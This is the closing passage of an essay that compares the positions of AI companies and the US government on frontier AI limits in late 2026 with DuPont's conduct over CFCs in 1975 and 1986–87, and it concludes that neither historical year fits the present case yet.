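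The strongest single fact supports the view that neither year fits. In 1986 and 1987 the American government was asking for far more than DuPont would accept, so the company's argument about European competitors mainly affected the kind of limit it would face. In late 2026 several companies are asking for more than their government will accept. A company that fears foreign rivals gains nothing by steering officials towards a common limit when they have no plan to impose any limit.

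DuPont's 1975 promise is also a plausible comparison. It left the standard of proof vague, and the company took 13 years to act on it. Anthropic's February policy leaves about as much to Anthropic's own judgement. The policy is weaker in one respect, because it applies only if Anthropic believes it is leading, while DuPont's promise did not depend on its market position.

The 1986 comparison fits the companies' requests well, but the government's position makes "neither" the better description for now. That could change in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami and could trade access to chips for limits that both sides can check. It could also change after the new Congress takes office in January, because a serious bill binding only American developers would give the companies the reason DuPont had in 1986 to want a treaty that binds their rivals too.
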